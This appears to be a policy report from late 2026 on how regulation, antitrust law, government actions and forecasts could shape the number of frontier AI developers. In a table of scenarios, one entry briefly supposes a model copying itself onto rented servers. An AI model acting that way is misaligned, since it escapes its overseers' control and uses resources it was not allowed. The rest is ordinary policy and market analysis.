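Much of the law depends on a model's release, which gives regulators a date, a named product and thousands of unpaid testers. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report on a new frontier model when it makes the model available to others. A recital in the EU's AI Act excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could disagree about whether research on the next model is essential to a product.

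Regulators also lose their main penalty when a developer withholds a model. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, but that has no effect on a model that isn't for sale. Public indices become less useful to regulators too, because they leave out unreleased models.

Ball's proposal to regulate the company as a whole would cover internal models, but regulators would still have to learn about them in time. METR published its view of Anthropic's mid-July models 16 weeks later, on 5 November. A law could require developers to notify the regulator when a new model starts doing substantial work inside the company, and to report serious internal incidents even if no customer was affected. It could also entitle the regulator to embedded evaluators' unredacted reports. At OpenAI, Transluce's full findings will go to a committee of the foundation that controls the company,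 and no public authority is entitled to a copy.

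## How governments and joint bodies could reshape the industry

Governments can change how many developers there are, because they can decide who may sell a model, who may buy chips and whether rivals may cooperate. Each kind of rule can protect large companies or help new ones, depending on its design.

| Tool | Usual effect | Counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to release a model | Protects large firms, which spread the cost over more sales | The law can exempt small firms, and approval helps an unknown firm win customers' trust |
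| Export controls | Protect domestic leaders from foreign rivals | The leaders lose foreign sales, and buyers abroad turn to open-weight models |
| Government purchasing | Protects approved suppliers | One large order can finance a newcomer |
| Subsidies | Open the market if they pay for shared compute | Large firms are often better at winning public money |
| State ownership | Leaves few developers, or one | A public developer could license its model to everyone |
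| Permission for rivals to cooperate | Protects the members | Shared tests spare small firms the cost of designing their own |

Suppose the testing and paperwork for a licence cost $50 million. That is 0.5% of revenue for a company that sells $10 billion a year and 25% for one that sells $200 million. The licence adds to the fixed cost in the free-entry formula, so the market supports fewer firms.

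Export controls can also hurt the companies they are supposed to protect. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the largest closed models under export control but exempted published weights, so a company could have avoided the control by giving its model away. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

A government can also refuse to buy any model that hasn't passed a federal test. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the strength of such a rule depends on how well CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, can keep up with every frontier release. A short-staffed centre would probably test the best-known models first and leave newcomers waiting.

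State ownership is the least developed option in the United States. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI and, within 360 days, send Congress a plan for overseeing it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the plan could include nationalisation. MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, welcomes this as a sign that the senators take the subject seriously.

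### What the US government did in 2026

Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. The administration also acted against individual companies, and in the summer it put export controls on an Anthropic model. In August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four Democratic colleagues demanded that the administration explain its standards for judging a model's national-security risk (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Unpredictable controls favour companies with other income, such as Google, because they can wait out a blocked release.

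The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company's products out of defence contracts. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

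The designation doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's business much, since its annualised revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October. The appeals court's reasoning could matter more, because the court accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and every developer of a closed model has that ability. If government departments applied that reasoning consistently, they would favour open-weight models they can run themselves, or developers that accept whatever terms the government sets.

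The White House has relied on voluntary promises from most of the leading companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the first deadlines under an accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September. The companies agreed the dates with the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December, each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

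The dates make it easy to see who has hired an auditor, but they don't cover when the audit must be finished, and a company that misses its date has broken only a promise. Six companies are looking for auditors in the same few weeks, and few organisations know how to inspect a frontier developer, so a smaller company that wants an auditor next year may find the good ones busy. Amazon, which also develops frontier models, isn't among the six.

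Federal testers may not be fully independent either. In November, the Associated Press reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). If the report is right, a company that has quarrelled with the administration has reason to worry about how the government will treat its next model.

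### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a testing regime, and the government could block dangerous models. The bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act |
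|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main power over release | No release without approval | Government can block a dangerous model | Commerce Secretary can block a dangerous model |
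| Distinctive feature | A full licensing system | No binding federal safety standards | Binding standards, and liability for models' unintended harm to others |

MONITOR is the most likely to slow newcomers, because every advanced model would need approval before it earned any revenue. FRONTIER would require less of them. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte said the July version would spare smaller companies by covering only those that invest heavily in AI research. In that version, the Commerce Department would license the verification organisations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If the department licensed only a few, developers would have to wait for them.

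Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which would close the gap left by laws that apply only on release. CAISI could also require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a set level of human oversight. These requirements could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

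A limit on growth could keep the companies in the same order. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some index, a follower scores 80, and neither may improve by more than 10% a quarter. After a year at the limit they score about 146 and 117, so the follower is still 20% behind. If the limit applied only above a score of 100, the follower could catch up. Congress would have to choose between protecting the leader and allowing more companies to reach the frontier.

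SAFE's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR measured, it would grow 32-fold over those 18 months.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today. Hashim thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. That may be right, but the draft doesn't fit the common suspicion that large developers want heavy rules to shut out small rivals, because a company with that aim would ask for expensive licences.

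A coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute had already asked the Senate for something stronger. Its September letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), called for mandatory government standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. All three bills give states that freedom. This is a considerable change from July, when a sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act presented uniform national rules as an alternative to fifty sets of state rules.

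None of this will become law quickly. SAFE was still a discussion draft in early December, and bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, but to enact a bill they will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

### Europe and China

The European Commission can already inspect models and restrict their sale, powers that American legislators are still debating. The EU also wants more European developers. In November the Commission's president said Europe was planning seven large computing centres for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. Anthropic would spend roughly that much on compute in a year at its third-quarter rate, so the money could support several specialised developers but probably not several frontier ones.

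Since 2023, China has required many public chatbots and similar services to pass a security assessment and register. The rules don't cover models a company uses only for its own research. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. This suggests that a market can require official approval and still have more than a handful of firms, though few of the registered companies were near the frontier. In November 2026, the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a system's whole life cycle.

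### When rivals may agree to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. Dario Amodei separately called for pacing development in September. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body.

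An agreement could let developers delay launches for extra safety tests without losing customers to each other, which no company can arrange alone. Suppose two developers each expect to earn $10 billion from their next model. If one delays by four weeks, it loses $2 billion of sales to the other. If both delay, each gives up perhaps $300 million of early sales, which both would accept for a safer launch. But each could still gain $2 billion by breaking the agreement, so somebody has to check compliance and punish cheating.

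American antitrust law makes such agreements risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most cooperation, but they automatically condemn plain agreements to fix prices or limit output. A safety motive isn't enough to make one legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

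| What rivals agree to do | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| Share test results and warnings about dangerous abilities | Usually lawful, if they leave out prices and release plans |
| Write common tests that any company can use | Usually lawful |
| Lobby together for a law that slows everyone | Lawful |
| Write a standard to keep out a competitor | Unlawful |
| Privately agree to delay models or limit compute | Probably unlawful |
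| Delay models because a statute requires it | Lawful |

The standards body would therefore be safest if it published tests that outsiders could use and left each company to decide when to release. It would still need safeguards against members using its standards to shut out competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic pipe. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that they could be liable under antitrust law. Three closed-model developers could do something similar by writing a security standard that no open-weight model could meet. Such a standard might be a sound safety rule, but companies that sell competing models shouldn't be the only ones to decide whether it is.

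Critics have good reason to suspect a cartel, because a pause could be profitable. More than two-thirds of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on research. If all developers had agreed to halve their research compute, Anthropic would have saved about $3 billion and turned its $693 million operating loss into a profit of about $2.3 billion, provided it could return the chips it no longer needed. Customers would also have stayed with existing models for longer.

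Carmakers have already misused this kind of cooperation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In 1999 the Commission had allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because this would lower buyers' electricity bills and reduce pollution. An AI agreement would be easier to defend if it resembled the washing-machine agreement, with a published standard, benefits that outsiders could measure and no limit on exceeding the standard.

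The cleanest solution is for Congress to say what coordination antitrust law allows. In July 2026 Senators Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill that would let AI companies share information about security threats and coordinate their responses (Office of Sen. Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). It was before the Senate Judiciary Committee (wtfvote.us, *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026). Amodei's idea of agreeing to train more slowly goes well beyond sharing warnings about security threats such as distillation, so it would probably need broader permission.

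The Defense Production Act can give companies a defence against antitrust claims if they join a government-sponsored voluntary agreement and officials approve and supervise the plan. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. The SI Force's deadlines don't automatically give companies the same protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that informal encouragement from officials was no defence for oil companies that had fixed prices.

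### Inspection, merger, a single leader or a joint project

According to press reports, Sam Altman spoke to OpenAI's staff in October 2026 about three ways out of the AI race. Countries could agree to international inspection, the leading laboratories could merge, or one company could get far enough ahead to stop the rest. The reports are second-hand accounts of internal remarks, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do. In early December, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly signed a milder call for standards to keep people in control of the future.

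A fourth option is a project that allied governments and private companies own together. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, 2025) bases its version on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Comsat, a private American company set up by Congress, managed Intelsat from 1964 and began with about 61% of the votes. Other countries bought shares, helped pay for the satellites and could use them. A permanent agreement in 1973 limited any one member to 40% of the votes.

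| | Who would control it | What would hold members to it | What would happen to firms outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| International inspection | Governments | Fear of losing chips or trade | They could train freely in countries that hadn't joined |
| Merger of laboratories | The merged company's owners and board | Ownership, though staff could leave | They would face a much larger competitor |
| One company far ahead | That company's board | Nothing, since it has no other members | They would have to stop if the leader could make them |
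| Allied public-private project | Member governments, weighted by investment | Shared costs and access to the models | They could become contractors, or compete without public money |

**Inspection** is the only one of Altman's three options that would keep several developers in business. Large data centres are hard to hide, and about 82% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and China, so those two governments could cover most large training runs by themselves. Inspectors would find it harder to detect better training methods or a model that AI agents were quietly improving. Enforcement could also fail, as it did with North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

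**A merger** would need approval from competition authorities, who would have strong reasons to refuse it. Even with approval, it would work only if nearly every strong developer joined. Google would have to separate its AI research from the rest of the company, and Chinese developers would not join. Researchers who disliked the result could leave and start a new company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. OpenAI made a more limited commitment in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to human-level AI first and to help that project, though OpenAI would judge when this had happened.

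**A single leader** is the worst of the four. It gives every company a reason to race for first place, and the evidence so far is against any of them getting a lasting lead. A company with such a lead would still have no legal power to stop the others. It could buy them or persuade a government to act, but if neither worked, it would have to use sabotage or force. Outsiders could not be sure that it would behave better than the rivals it had stopped.

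**The allied project** would handle control better, because members would know their votes before they paid. It would still reduce competition. Governments that had invested billions in one project would be tempted to steer chips and contracts towards it, and private developers might do better as its suppliers than as its rivals. Countries outside the project would have a strong reason to build their own, as the Soviet Union and its allies did when they founded Intersputnik in 1971. The result then was some duplicated satellite equipment, but a second AI project could lead to a race between two state-backed projects, each with more money than any of today's developers.

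## What forecasters and scenario studies expect, and how to check them

A scenario describes how events could unfold. Even an unlikely one can help a government or company test its plans. A forecast gives an event a probability, such as a 25% chance of a crash by 2030. People can later compare a forecast with what happened if it included a date and a clear definition of the event.

### Five scenarios without probabilities

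In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one actor dominates its development.

| Scenario | What happens | Who develops the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Training data and money run short, and progress slows | Many developers, though only the biggest are well placed after a crash |
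| Big AI | Capable agents spread, and the US restricts open weights | Five American companies |
| Diplomacy | A model copies itself onto rented servers, and governments start to cooperate | Three leading American companies; in one ending, a few licensed firms |
| Arms race | The US and China treat AI as a military asset | One secret American project involving three companies, and one Chinese consortium |
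| Take-off | AI takes over its own development | One American and one Chinese company, both well ahead of domestic rivals |

The team began with 25 factors and kept nine that were fairly independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. CFG discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. It then revised the storylines using comments from 20 outside experts, none of whom worked directly for the industry.

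CFG considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided against it. Readers can't work out probabilities by counting endings, because the team deliberately left out some plausible futures. For example, it dropped the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because it thought misuse mattered more for policy, not because it thought the combination was unlikely.

Readers can already compare the scenarios' early chapters with events. In Plateau, progress levels off by late 2026, which hasn't happened. In Arms race, Chinese companies stop publishing weights in the second half of 2026, but Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. In Big AI, a large American open-weight developer withholds the weights of its best model in 2026, as Meta did. Chinese companies are also more than a year behind by early 2027 in that scenario, but in December the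 best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind.

Of CFG's scenarios, Take-off fits events best so far. In that scenario, AI research in the leading American laboratories is running at 1.5 times its old speed by mid-2026, and a Chinese open-weight developer is close behind. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was 1.9 times. The match so far is weak evidence that the rest of Take-off will follow, because some of CFG's scenarios share the same opening and diverge later.

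### One researcher's probabilities

Matsuoka did assign probabilities in July 2026, to five outcomes for the years to 2030.

| Outcome | Probability | What happens | Closest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating oligopoly | 25% | Owners of paid-off chips set prices, and AI developers rent from them | Consolidation among chip owners, with any number of developers |
| Demand absorbs the build-out | 20% | Token use grows at least 2.5-fold a year, and all chip owners can pay their debts | Stable competition |
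| Value moves to the systems around models | 18% | Routing software, customer data and trust earn much of the profit | Stable competition, with some change in practice |
| Crash | 25% | Token use grows less than 1.7-fold a year, or the best models' prices fall along with cheap ones | Collapse, then consolidation |
| Geopolitical split | 12% | Export controls divide the market between Western closed models and Chinese open ones | No single pattern; each bloc has fewer rivals |

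The categories don't fit the four patterns well because Matsuoka was mainly asking who would make money from chips. The same chip owners could rent to two developers or to six, so the table gives no probability of consolidation among frontier developers. It also doesn't include an outcome where automated research gives one company a lasting lead. Matsuoka adds that the geopolitical split could happen within several of the other outcomes, so the five probabilities shouldn't add up to 100%.

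The probabilities are Matsuoka's judgement, informed by the cost and demand models but not calculated from them. Over five rounds of revision, the estimated chance of a crash rose from 15% to 30% and then fell to 25%. Matsuoka raised it after concluding that new chip buyers would never catch up with owners of older chips and that token counts overstated demand. Matsuoka later lowered it because businesses had only just begun to economise on tokens, and a few weeks of data were too little to show a lasting change.

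The estimate doubled during drafting and could easily change again. The five figures are also close to 20% each, which is what someone with no opinion would give. Matsuoka's expertise is in supercomputing, which is more useful for judging chip costs than for predicting mergers and bankruptcies.

The paper also discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped develop the models and drafts, and that comments from OpenAI's ChatGPT helped moderate the probabilities. Matsuoka points out that the paper's subject includes both companies' prospects. A forecast from a panel of independent people would deserve more weight, though the chatbots' involvement doesn't show that the figures are biased.

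Evidence since July is mixed. OpenRouter's token count has grown far faster than the absorption outcome requires, and Anthropic's share sale succeeded, something Matsuoka had listed as part of that outcome. But OpenAI's revenue and spending on OpenRouter have both recently stalled. Matsuoka wanted two quarters of data before settling on a new growth rate, so early 2027 would be a good time to revise the probabilities.

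### What betting markets measure

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 12 cents implies a probability of about 12%. Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* asks whether the AI industry will suffer a downturn by 31 December 2026. It pays out if at least three of these events happen within 90 days of the deadline:

- Nvidia's shares close 50% below their record.
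- A large fund of chip shares closes 40% below its record.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The rental price of an Nvidia H100 chip stays at $1 an hour or less for five days.
- Shares in TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Super Micro close 50% below their record.

The Polymarket price fell from 12% in August, after about $2.9 million of trading, to 6% on 10 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). Most of that fall probably reflects the shorter time left in the year. If the daily risk had stayed the same, 12% in August would have become 7 or 8% by 10 October. Both prices predate the steep falls in AI shares in November.

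Neither figure is the chance that a frontier developer will fail, because a payout requires three of the listed events. All three could be falls in share prices, with every company still paying its bills. If OpenAI went bankrupt and only one other listed event occurred, there would be no payout.

Looser wording gives a much higher probability. *AI bubble pops in 2026?*, a small play-money market, stood at 45% in December 2025, apparently with 24 traders. Either of two events would be enough for a "yes": a lasting 20% fall in the shares of seven large technology companies, or a 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100 share index that major financial media blamed on an AI bubble. A 20% fall in share prices is far more common than the events on Polymarket's list, though the two markets also had different amounts of time left.

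In other markets, traders bet on which company will have the best model. 商傳媒 reported that on 13 October traders gave Google a 70% chance of leading at the end of the month, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1%. Google was slightly behind Anthropic and OpenAI on Epoch AI's general index that month, so the traders were probably betting on a different ranking.

A contract on the exchange Kalshi pays out on the company with the highest average coding score on the LiveBench website at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. In late August traders gave Anthropic a nearly 60% chance, as 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports. An eight-member panel gave Anthropic 35.0%, OpenAI 36.7%, and a company that the exchange hadn't listed 9.5%. Anthropic led by about two points at the time, so the panel evidently expected new models to change the order before December.

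At least one prediction market covers developer practice. On 10 October traders saw a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The odds depend heavily on what counts as a pause. In September, for example, OpenAI paused training of its strongest model without halting all its research.

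Small details can decide the result of a forecasting question even when it looks simple. Shortly before Anthropic listed its shares, traders on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave a 65.5% chance to a value between $1.50 trillion and $1.75 trillion, and 18% to the next bracket up. The Associated Press put the company's value after the first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion, the boundary between the two brackets.

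None of these markets covers how many frontier developers will survive. A better question would be how many separately controlled companies will have a model within six months of the leader on Epoch AI's general index on 31 December 2028.

### How older predictions turned out

Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the frontier tended towards natural monopoly, with intense competition behind it. They were right about the competition, and a few closed models still have the highest prices. But no company has a monopoly, and the lead has passed from one company to another. They also described a tendency without giving a date or a number of firms, so supporters can always say that the monopoly is still coming.

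The number of developers at the frontier depends on the standard used to count them. The count of 16 in November 2024 included every developer that had passed the original GPT-4, an old model by then. In December 2026, at least five were within six months of the leader: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Amazon. The fall from 16 to five mostly reflects the stricter test, so it isn't evidence that eleven companies dropped out.

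Predictions that only a handful of developers would remain by the end of 2025 were right for closed models but wrong for open ones. Interconnects counted four substantive sellers of closed models.

Some people put money on their predictions. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed that Remmelt would pay $5,000 if no crash came by the end of 2026, and Marcus $25,000 if one did. At those odds Remmelt breaks even if the chance of a crash is one in six. They defined a crash as at least two of the following:

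- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

Both developers' revenues were many times higher than those limits in 2025 and again in 2026. At most one condition can still be met, so Remmelt has lost. The limits were so low that the industry could have had a severe downturn without revenues falling below them.

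The Brier score is a common way to score forecasts. It squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the downturn in Polymarket's question doesn't happen, a 6% forecast scores 0.0036 and a 45% forecast scores about 0.20. A single result can't show that a forecast was wrong, since an event with a 25% chance should fail to happen three times out of four. Forecasters need to answer many questions before anyone can tell how good they are.

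### Six indicators to watch

The token and price limits below come from Matsuoka's work, and the chip rent threshold comes from Polymarket. The other thresholds are rules of thumb.

| Indicator | Source | How often | What would favour which pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent developers within six months of the leader | Epoch AI's general index | After major releases | Three or more for several years: stable competition. One or two for a year: consolidation |
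| Operating results of Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic's filings; press reports on OpenAI until it lists | Quarterly for Anthropic, irregular for OpenAI | Both profitable for a year: stable competition. Large losses and a failed funding round: collapse |
| Token use and spending | OpenRouter | Weekly | Both growing about 1.9-fold a year or more: stable competition. Tokens up but spending flat for two quarters: collapse |
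| Price of the best model on general sale | Developers' price lists | At each release | Steady: stable competition. A cut of more than 30%: collapse. A rise with no close rival: consolidation |
| Hourly rent of an H100 | SiliconData's index | Daily | $1 or less: collapse |
| Time from first internal use to general sale | Developers' risk reports and outside evaluators | Every few months | More than six months at several companies: a change in practice |

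The $1 rent is a sensible warning level. In Matsuoka's cost model, a new GB300 moves about 2.6 times as much data as an H100 and costs $2.75 an hour, including its purchase price. If an H100 rents for $1 an hour, a GB300 doing similar work can rent for only about $2.60, so its owner loses money.

Several of these signs are ambiguous on their own. A large price cut could mean that a developer has found a much cheaper way to run its model, but it is more worrying if token use grows slowly and operating losses widen at the same time. A long delay before release suggests consolidation only if outside evaluators find that the withheld model speeds up research far more than rivals' tools do.
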